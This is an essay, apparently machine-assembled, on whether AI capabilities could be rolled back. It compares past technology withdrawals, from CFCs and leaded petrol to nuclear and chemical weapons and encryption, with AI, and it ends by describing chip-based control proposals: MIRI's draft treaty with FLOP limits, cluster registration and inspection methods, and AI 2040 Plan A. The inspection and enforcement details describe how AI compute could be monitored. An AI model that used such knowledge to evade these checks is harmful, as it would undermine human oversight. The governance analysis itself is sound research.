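# Could AI capabilities be rolled back? AI and the conditions under which past technologies were withdrawn

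## What rolling back a technology means, and what there is to roll back in AI

Rollback is the withdrawal of a technology, or of something it can do, after people have started using it, so that less of it is available than before. Governments and companies have rolled back chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that thinned the ozone layer), leaded petrol and chemical weapons, and South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs. Artificial intelligence is now widely used, and some researchers ask whether it could also be rolled back if governments decided it was too dangerous. Much of the dispute is about chips. Controls on a few chemical manufacturers took CFCs off the market, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced processors that AI runs on. But a trained AI model, unlike a refrigerant, is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and businesses have begun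 to build their work around AI.

### Rollback, freeze and decline

Researchers who study the end of polluting industries use the word phase-out for much the same thing. In *From terminating to transforming*, Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021) define phase-outs as interventions meant to end technologies, substances or practices that people consider harmful. The tools they list include bans, taxes, performance standards and the removal of subsidies. Rollback is a slightly wider term because it also covers a company withdrawing its own product. A rollback can be partial. According to *Killing the coal*, a study of how societies give up coal power, most parts of a large technical system disappear gradually and never completely. A rollback can also be temporary. Rinscheid and colleagues point out that Sweden adopted a nuclear phase-out and later reversed it.

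Only deliberate withdrawal counts as rollback, so a product that declines because it loses its customers does not qualify. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on technologies that people delayed or gave up, includes the early electric car. In the 1900s, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as their rivals, but they then lost their buyers to petrol cars without anyone withdrawing them. AI companies likewise retire old models all the time because newer ones do the same work better, and the public ends up with more AI than it had. *Killing the coal* separates the passive "fading out" of a system from the active effort of phasing it out. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation*, a handbook chapter from 2026, draws a similar line between systems that weaken under uncoordinated pressure and systems that governments dismantle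 on purpose.

Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built, and Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. These cases show that states sometimes pass up powerful weapons, but they are weak evidence about rollback, because a state that never had a weapon has no forces trained to use it and no plans that depend on it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that military bans in general may be easier to achieve before armies have come to rely on the weapon.

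For AI, the most important distinction is between a rollback and a freeze. A freeze stops further advances but leaves existing technology in use. Most of the detailed plans for restraining AI are freezes, including those from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers expect AI development to end in catastrophe if it continues on its present course. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research. Barnett (2026) builds on that agreement in *The Closing Window* and would let people keep running existing systems, on the ground that these are not yet catastrophically dangerous. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says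 that ChatGPT "wouldn't have to go away" and would merely change less often.

A freeze and a rollback can overlap. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones at a given time. If a government enforced the ban on deployment against a model that already had users, the freeze would become a rollback for those users. But the MIRI work is mainly about stopping the next model, and an argument that a freeze is feasible does not by itself show that anyone could withdraw a model already released.

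### How an AI capability comes to exist

An AI capability is something a model can do, such as write working software or find a security flaw in it. To build capabilities, AI developers use processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and pack them by the thousand into data centres. This resource is called compute, and it is measured in arithmetic operations or numbers of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking.

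Training comes next, in which developers build a model from data. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers feed it text, images or sound, and a program compares its output with the correct one and adjusts the connections slightly when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and largest stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

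Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, one for the strength of each connection. The model card for *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, the usual term for weights when counting them. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the weights and run it. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so customers can send requests and receive answers but can't download the weights.

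The last step is inference, which means running the finished model, as happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training does. Barnett estimates a few GPUs, compared with 10,000 or 100,000 to train a frontier model. But serving millions of users takes many copies at once, and most of the world's AI compute goes to running models. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. Inference compute can also increase capability. Reasoning systems work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more compute. The capability someone gets from a set of weights therefore depends partly on how many chips they have.

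### Objects, files and knowledge

The chips, and the buildings and power lines around them, are the only physical objects among these ingredients. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and two people can't use the same computing power at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* bases much of its case for controlling AI through hardware on these properties, and on the fact that large data centres are hard to hide and chips are easy to count.

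A model's weights are a file, and Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once a developer has published such a file, nobody can recall it. Unpublished weights are easier to withdraw, but Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Developers spread copies over many chips during training and save intermediate versions, so even a company that honestly deleted a model would struggle to prove to a foreign government that no copy remained.

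The rest is knowledge of network design, training methods and the tricks that make a training run succeed. Much of it is in published papers or known to researchers, who take it with them when they change jobs. In the 1970s the United States government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Developers can also copy capabilities without having a model's weights, by training a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who did it with as few as 1,000 examples.

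Because of this mixture, the order in which a government removes the parts matters. If it destroyed every copy of a model but left the chips and the knowledge, the model would be gone only until someone trained another. If it took away the chips, the files would survive, but nobody could do much with them. Much of the argument about reversal is therefore about hardware. A freeze is also easier than a rollback, because to stop training an inspector has to find clusters of thousands of chips, while to stop someone from running an existing model the inspector may have to find only a few.

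### Three levels of rollback

Rolling back AI can mean three things of very different difficulty.

Level 1 is the withdrawal of one model or product, as in the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. If the developer has kept the weights private, it can withdraw the model by closing off access. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) argues that developers should prepare for this, so that they can quickly remove a feature or a whole model and limit the harm to customers who relied on it. Such a withdrawal hardly changes what AI is available, since most users can switch to a rival. Some effects also outlast the model. An employer that used AI to screen applicants still has the staff it hired that way and the procedures it built around the software. *AI Debris* (2026) sets out a protocol for cleaning up such effects.

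Level 2 is the removal of one kind of capability or use from all providers. Detailed help with making biological weapons is the obvious candidate. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Those companies acted only on their own products, whereas a level 2 rollback would bind every provider. It would also have to find a way to deal with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. A government may settle for banning the use while leaving the capability in the model, as it does with many tools that have lawful purposes. For military AI, Lamberth and Scharre think a total ban is unworkable, but that states could prohibit certain applications if the rules were clear and each state could check on the others.

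Level 3 is a reduction in the general capability of the AI available to the world. States might, for example, switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips have no power. Barnett mentions this as a last resort if nobody trusts subtler ways of monitoring chips, and notes that it would give up the economic benefits of running AI. A milder version would leave some chips on and limit what they may run, so that people had, for example, the AI of a few years earlier. Both versions would reduce AI's general abilities along with its dangerous ones.

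### Six conditions and three views

Writers who try to explain why some technologies went away and others did not tend to credit the same features. Six of them come up again and again:

- Few holders: only a small number of parties can use the capability without someone else's permission.
- Available substitutes: users can turn to something else that does the job at a bearable cost.
- Concentrated producers: a few firms or states make an input without which nobody can build or run the capability.
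- Verifiability: outsiders can check whether a party has really given the thing up.
- Low economic dependence: people could lose the technology without serious damage to their incomes, businesses or public services.
- Shared perception of harm: the parties whose cooperation is necessary agree that the technology does serious damage, or soon will.

A technology can have hundreds of millions of users but only a few holders. OpenAI can close the account of someone who uses ChatGPT, but a company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers is a holder and doesn't need anyone's permission to use it.

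The list summarises other people's explanations, which rest on a small number of cases. Lamberth and Scharre draw three factors from the history of arms control: the number of countries that must agree, the ability to verify compliance, and the balance between how horrible a weapon seems and how useful it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, to scientific agreement, identifiable alternatives and economic arrangements that dealt with who would bear the costs. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the harder case on most of them, though the ratings are one author's qualitative judgement.

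Nobody has shown that each of the six conditions is necessary, or that together they are sufficient. They can also conflict. States have been much readier to give up chemical weapons than nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the lower military value of chemical weapons. A condition may also be a result of the rollback it is meant to explain. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* argues that the threat of deep cuts brought about substitutes for CFCs, contrary to the common belief that the substitutes were ready before governments acted. The conditions are therefore useful as a list of things to investigate about AI, but it would be a mistake to judge whether AI can be rolled back by counting how many it meets.

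There are three competing views on whether AI could be rolled back. The first is that governments could reverse AI by controlling chips, because few companies can make them and no model runs without them. This view relies largely on the mechanisms in the MIRI proposals, but would use them to achieve more than most of those proposals intend. The second is that governments could not take AI back, and would not want to, because it is already too useful and too many people have it. The third is that governments and companies can withdraw single models and particular uses (levels 1 and 2), but cannot lower the general level of AI capability in the world.

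## The conditions under which deployed technologies have been withdrawn before

Governments have withdrawn both ordinary commercial products and weapons owned by states. CFCs and leaded petrol had enormous markets, and they disappeared as manufacturers and refiners changed what they sold. South Africa destroyed its nuclear bombs, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range missiles, and states destroyed the chemical weapons they had declared. Two further cases test how far the six conditions explain such reversals. In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, and in 2025 five European states began to leave a treaty under which they had given up landmines.

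### CFCs

Chemists at General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s as a cheap, non-poisonous refrigerant. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, and that each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Companies reporting to the American chemical industry's trade association made about 812,500 tonnes of the two main CFCs that year, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989). Their output fell below 600,000 tonnes by 1982 as Americans stopped using CFCs in spray cans, but other uses grew, and output was back to 806,000 tonnes by 1987.

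A few companies dominated CFC production. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) counts fewer than half a dozen major producers and estimates that DuPont had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. There were also smaller producers, and *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that thirteen companies founded the joint programmes that tested CFC substitutes. In 1987 the United States and the European Community made about three quarters of the reported output of the two main CFCs, although these figures leave out China and the Soviet Union.

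This concentration shaped the Montreal Protocol. McDonald explains that CFC users were too scattered to monitor, so negotiators limited each country's production, imports and exports. The original 1987 text required members to freeze production of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level by 1993 and 50% by 1998.

DuPont resisted regulation of CFCs for more than a decade. It argued in the 1970s that governments should wait for stronger scientific evidence, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It lost most of its aerosol business anyway. The consumer products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, other companies followed, and the US government banned nearly all aerosol uses in 1978. European producers went on selling to aerosol makers, while American producers had spare capacity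 and could not raise their prices in real terms for over ten years.

By the mid-1980s, CFCs were a poor business for DuPont. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the engineering skill to make them. But no customer would pay that price while CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. In September 1986, DuPont came out in favour of an international limit. The company said it was following the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to its commercial interests and to the threat of stricter rules at home, which would have hurt American producers but not European ones.

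The timing partly supports them. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but when DuPont accepted a limit on CFCs, researchers still disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process had caused it. Strong evidence that chlorine was responsible came only in late 1987, from aircraft measurements made public just after governments had signed the Protocol. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had therefore accepted a limit before the evidence was firm, and the later measurements helped lead it to end production. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

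Substitutes for CFCs were only partly ready. DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for them in the late 1970s, but the candidates were all too toxic or too expensive, and it stopped in the early 1980s when new scientific reports lowered the forecasts of ozone loss. In March 1988 company officials still thought alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont then spent more than $75 million over two years, and by 1989 it was promising commercial production of a new refrigerant by the end of 1990. Rather than wait, electronics companies cleaned their circuit boards with water or found ways to avoid cleaning them. Users could bear the higher prices because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner.

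Production of controlled ozone-depleting substances had almost ended by 2010. Weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, it fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes in 2010, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's progress report *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012). Rich countries ended CFC production in 1996 and developing countries in 2010, apart from small exemptions.

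Two things outside the six conditions also helped. Members of the Protocol agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones convert, and by the end of 2010 it had approved 6,875 projects and activities. Verification relied mostly on countries' own production figures, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 American government scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards.

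### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. The danger was clear by 1924, when five workers died and dozens went to hospital after exposure at a Standard Oil refinery in the United States. But the additive was cheap and it worked, and by the 1970s almost all the petrol in the world contained lead.

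Refiners could get the same performance without lead by upgrading their equipment or using other additives. In the United States, catalytic converters gave them a separate reason to do so. Most new American cars from 1975 onwards had these converters, which remove other pollutants from exhaust but are ruined by lead. Filling stations therefore had to stock unleaded petrol, and drivers switched to it as they replaced their cars. Old engines could keep using leaded petrol in the meantime.

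According to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership hails end of lead use in gasoline*, Japan finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1983, the United States in 1996 and the European Union in 2000, and leaded petrol still had more than half of the world market in 1996. In 2002, when the United Nations began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that the campaign paid for advice and public blood testing, helped arrange investment in refineries, and met resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Sub-Saharan Africa switched to unleaded petrol in 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021, about half a century after the first governments began to restrict it.

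By the end, Innospec, an American-owned firm with a plant in England, made all of the world's tetraethyl lead. Stopping its production would in principle have cut off the world's supply, but nobody forced it to stop. Innospec had hoped to leave the motor fuel business by the end of 2012, but it went on supplying Afghanistan, Algeria, Iraq, Burma, Yemen and North Korea. According to AVweb's *Avgas Safe*, the company said it had timed its exit to those countries' conversion to unleaded petrol. It ended production for cars only around 2020, a year before the last leaded petrol pumps closed. Innospec was the only maker left largely because the others had quit a shrinking market, so its monopoly explains little about why the decline began. It still makes the additive for small piston-engined aircraft, whose operators have been slower to find a replacement.

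### Weapons that governments destroyed

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up voluntarily, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2020). Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. South Africa had only six finished bombs, each containing 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a seventh that was partly complete, according to *Arsenal and Missile Types*, a country profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not admit that the bombs had existed until March 1993.

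South Africa's white minority government built nuclear bombs because it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa. By 1990 that threat had faded, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Soviet Union was in decline. The government could therefore give up the bombs without a substitute. It also expected the country, which was isolated from the world economy, to gain more from giving them up than from keeping them. How dangerous the bombs were had little to do with the decision.

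Outside inspectors came only after South Africa had taken the bombs apart and destroyed most of the records, so they had to reconstruct what had happened, with full cooperation from South African officials. Kelley (2023), the only weapons engineer on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection team, describes the work in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Checking the weapons programme took about 30 person-days in the field, and reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds more. The inspectors understood the main facts within six months, but the IAEA did not formally conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010, 17 years after de Klerk's announcement. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is to keep the evidence until inspectors have analysed it.

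Eight states declared stockpiles of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, and Russia and the United States held most of the total. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, sent inspectors to watch the destruction. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, bringing the total verified as destroyed to 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). The original deadline was 2007. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of safely destroying nerve agents and mustard gas near towns whose residents did not want incinerators.

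Armies lost little by giving up chemical weapons, since they had others that worked better. But the 72,304 tonnes include only what states declared. Some states are believed to keep secret reserves, according to the Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone*. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. The ordinary chemical industry can also make many of the ingredients, so there was never a small group of producers for the treaty to control.

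The missile case had the most extensive verification. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Some of these missiles could reach their targets within about ten minutes, which left leaders very little time to decide whether a warning was real. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and visited its bases at short notice. For 13 years, inspectors also lived outside a missile factory in the other country and checked the vehicles leaving it. Both sides kept similar missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, so neither gave up the capability entirely.

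The treaty collapsed in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. In 2014 the United States had accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit. The United States and Russia have since fielded missiles of this range again.

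### Landmines and encryption

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines had more than 160 members, whereas the INF Treaty had only two, either of which could end it. The landmine treaty's members destroyed over 55 million stored mines, despite lacking many of the advantages of the other weapons cases. Mines are cheap, dozens of countries had them, and many could make them. The treaty also has no permanent inspectors and relies mostly on members' own reports. It drew support because mines injured civilians, often years after a war had ended. But Russia, China and the United States, which had some of the largest stockpiles, never joined.

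Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led five of its neighbours to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They said they needed mines to defend their borders against an army that used them freely. Finland had destroyed about a million of its mines only a decade earlier. Within weeks of the decisions, Finnish and Lithuanian officials were discussing starting production the following year. The members had destroyed their stocks, but they still had the knowledge and industry needed to replace them.

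The attempt to restrict encryption is the one clear failure, and encryption is the technology that most resembles a file of model weights. In the 1990s, US rules generally limited exported software to 40-bit encryption keys so that American intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of values an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and the 128-bit keys available to Americans had about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1997 a graduate student in California broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary workstations.

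The export rules did change what most people used. Freethink's *Governing AGI* argues that software companies disliked maintaining separate American and foreign versions, so the weaker one became the world's default, which reduced security even in the United States. This slightly overstates the effect, since companies such as Netscape offered Americans a stronger version. But anyone determined to get strong encryption could. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a computer. The government dropped its criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1996 and most of the export limits in 2000. By then, online shopping and banking needed strong encryption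 everywhere.

### The cases against the six conditions

The table sets out how far each condition held when governments acted. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably go the other way.

| Case | Few holders | Available substitutes | Concentrated producers | Verifiability | Low economic dependence | Shared perception of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | No, but users had to keep buying | Partly in 1987, widely by the mid-1990s | Yes | Yes, from production figures and air measurements | No | Yes, and firmer after 1988 | Nearly complete by 2010 |
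| Leaded petrol | No, but users had to keep buying | Yes, with investment in refineries | Only near the end | Yes, by testing fuel | No | Slow to form | Ended for cars in 2021; continues in small aircraft |
| South Africa's bombs | Yes, one | Not needed once the threat faded | Yes, the state itself | Partly, and only afterwards | Yes | Minor | Complete; not reversed |
| Declared chemical weapons | Fairly few, eight states | Yes, other weapons | No | Good for declared stocks, poor for hidden ones | Yes | Yes | Declared stocks gone by 2023 |
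| INF missiles | Yes, two | Yes, sea- and air-launched missiles | Yes, the two states | Strong until 2001 | Yes | Yes in 1987, much weaker by 2019 | 2,692 destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |
| Landmines | No | Partly | No | Weak | Yes | Among members, until 2022 | Over 55 million destroyed; five members left |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No | No, and dependence grew | No | Failed |

A substitute comes closest to being a necessary condition for withdrawal. In all five of the main reversals, users either had something else that did the job or no longer needed it done. The departures from the landmine treaty fit this pattern, because the five states left when they again needed what mines provide and judged that their other weapons could not fully provide it. The CFC case shows that a substitute need not be on sale when governments act, as long as companies have a fair idea of how to make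 one and expect to profit from it.

Low economic dependence looks helpful but not necessary for withdrawal. Hardly any technology was more widespread than leaded petrol, yet it was withdrawn. Drivers needed fuel that worked in their engines, and once refineries could supply it without lead, few cared about the difference. Dependence mostly affected how long withdrawal took. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs in about a year and a half and the superpowers destroyed their missiles in three years, but leaded petrol took about fifty. Chemical weapons are an exception, because destroying them took 26 years even though no economy relied on them.

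Whether the number of producers or the number of holders matters more depends largely on how long the product lasts. Drivers need more petrol every week or two, so a government can end the use of leaded petrol by stopping the supply, however many drivers there are. Bombs and artillery shells last for decades, so someone has to find and destroy each one, which is far easier if only a few states have them. Software and model weights fit neither pattern, because they do not wear out and, once they have been copied, their users no longer need the original producer. AI chips last for years, as shells do, but they eventually need replacing.

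Having few producers makes a technology easier to withdraw only if someone pressures them or gives them a reason to cooperate. CFC producers faced pressure and had a reason to cooperate, but the one remaining supplier for leaded petrol had neither until the market had almost gone.

Verifiability seems to matter most between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union would not have scrapped their missiles without inspections, since each would have been in danger if the other had cheated. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons alone and invited inspectors later, and a country that bans leaded petrol gets cleaner air whether or not its neighbours do the same. Agreement about harm matters more when many parties have to act together. It mattered a great deal for CFCs, because one large country that kept producing them could have undone much of what the others achieved, but it mattered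 little for South Africa, which needed nobody's consent.

A technology can meet most of the six conditions and still not be withdrawn. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would hand nuclear technology over to an international body. It was then the only country that had or produced atomic bombs, no economy depended on them, and after Hiroshima nobody doubted the harm, but the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects explanations that include the growing hostility of the Cold War, excessive secrecy, concerns about sovereignty and the Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. The six conditions do not cover whether a proposal seems fair to the party that is behind.

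The conditions that lead to a technology's withdrawal also don't show whether the withdrawal will last. CFCs and leaded petrol are unlikely to return, because refrigerators, cars and refineries no longer use them and nobody would gain much by going back. INF missiles and landmines came back when relations between states got worse. A rollback appears most likely to last when a better product has taken over the market, and least likely when it depends on rivals continuing to trust each other.

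### Limits of the historical evidence

Seven cases are not enough to determine which conditions matter. The conditions tend to occur together, and encryption, the only outright failure in the table, lacked all six, so we cannot tell from that case which of them was decisive. Researchers also drew up the list partly by studying the successes it is supposed to explain, such as the withdrawal of CFCs, so it will naturally fit those cases.

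Most of the cases in the table were included because governments achieved something, which makes reversal look easier than it is. Failed attempts to withdraw a technology attract less attention and are harder to find. A count of all attempts, successful or not, would help in estimating the chances for AI, but nobody has a complete one.

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that there is a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that arrived and the arms treaties that failed but forget the technologies that were abandoned. These include radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a planned Soviet forerunner of the internet, and an American project to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect radio communications. People who come across such a case often assume, sometimes correctly, that the technology would never have worked, but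 Maas also finds other causes, including cost, bureaucratic infighting and, in a few cases, real concern about risk. He thinks the known cases are probably an undercount.

Maas's argument is a fair reason not to treat every powerful technology as unstoppable, and AI Impacts, a research group, has made a similar case using valuable technologies that nobody pursued. Most of these projects never reached ordinary use, but two of Maas's examples come closer to a rollback. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, and treaties ended the weather modification that the United States had used in the Vietnam War. Developers found it easier to abandon a technology when it needed a long and uncertain programme with no profit along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, but Maas judges these features to be weaker or absent in AI.

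Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software with uses across the whole economy, that private companies lead its development and that governments do not agree about its dangers. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but argues that the comparison can still be useful. Some works borrow ideas such as deterrence to describe competition between states. Others look for mistakes to avoid, or use bold proposals from the 1940s to show that governments have at least discussed giving up powerful technology. The differences can also be instructive, as when researchers conclude that a copy of the IAEA would not work for AI. Hatz repeats two warnings from these works, that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise and that nuclear weapons are a single case.

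Those uses don't require AI to be much like a bomb, but forecasting does require a close likeness to the past case. Someone who argues that governments could roll back AI because they rolled back CFCs has to show that AI resembles CFCs in whatever made the Montreal Protocol work, and scholars still disagree about what that was. Maxwell and Briscoe think that politics, science and profit were all necessary. Falkner puts more weight on the companies' control of the technology, especially after 1987. Even in 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the Protocol could serve as a model for climate policy. The cost of replacing CFCs had been spread across many industries, whereas the cost of cutting carbon emissions would fall heavily on a few, which would have strong reason to oppose the cuts.

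## The view that control of AI chips makes reversal possible

The case for reversing AI by controlling its hardware follows the example of CFCs, where governments controlled producers rather than users. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the MIRI agreement's lead author names the Montreal Protocol as one of its precedents, but warns his audience not to think of the proposal as "a super normal thing".

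Supporters of this view point out that few factories make AI chips and that large data centres are hard to hide. Sellers also keep records of who bought their chips, so states that cooperated could find most of the existing ones, decide who gets new ones and check what the owners do with them. MIRI notes that AI chips typically last only a few years, so whoever controls the supply of new ones gradually comes to control the world's stock.

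Two groups have turned this argument into detailed designs. Both want to control chips, but they disagree about how much AI the world should have afterwards.

### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs it. MIRI thinks both countries are essential, because if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

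The central rules limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
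| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation developers already use to train models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so MIRI would limit computation instead and leave a margin for error.

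Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft converts the speed of other chips into "H100-equivalents". The threshold of 16 is based on the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist could still train small models, but a banned training run on unregistered chips would be impractically slow. MIRI expects this limit to be hard to enforce, because small clusters are much harder to find than large ones.

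Each country would have 120 days to gather its registered clusters into declared sites. Large data centres could stay in place under the same owners, while smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings and be used remotely by their owners. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Countries outside the agreement generally could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join.

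Inspectors would check that nobody at the declared sites was using the chips for banned training. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so one option is to fit slow cables that allow only inference. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras or rerun a sample of the declared work. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

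Limits on chips would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, few enough for governments to track many of them individually.

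Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a dangerous project by cyberattack or bomb its data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Any country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. For that country, the freeze would become close to a rollback. MIRI acknowledges that such rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

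### AI 2040: Plan A

The second design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It tells a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the design in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests and cheat when that benefits them.

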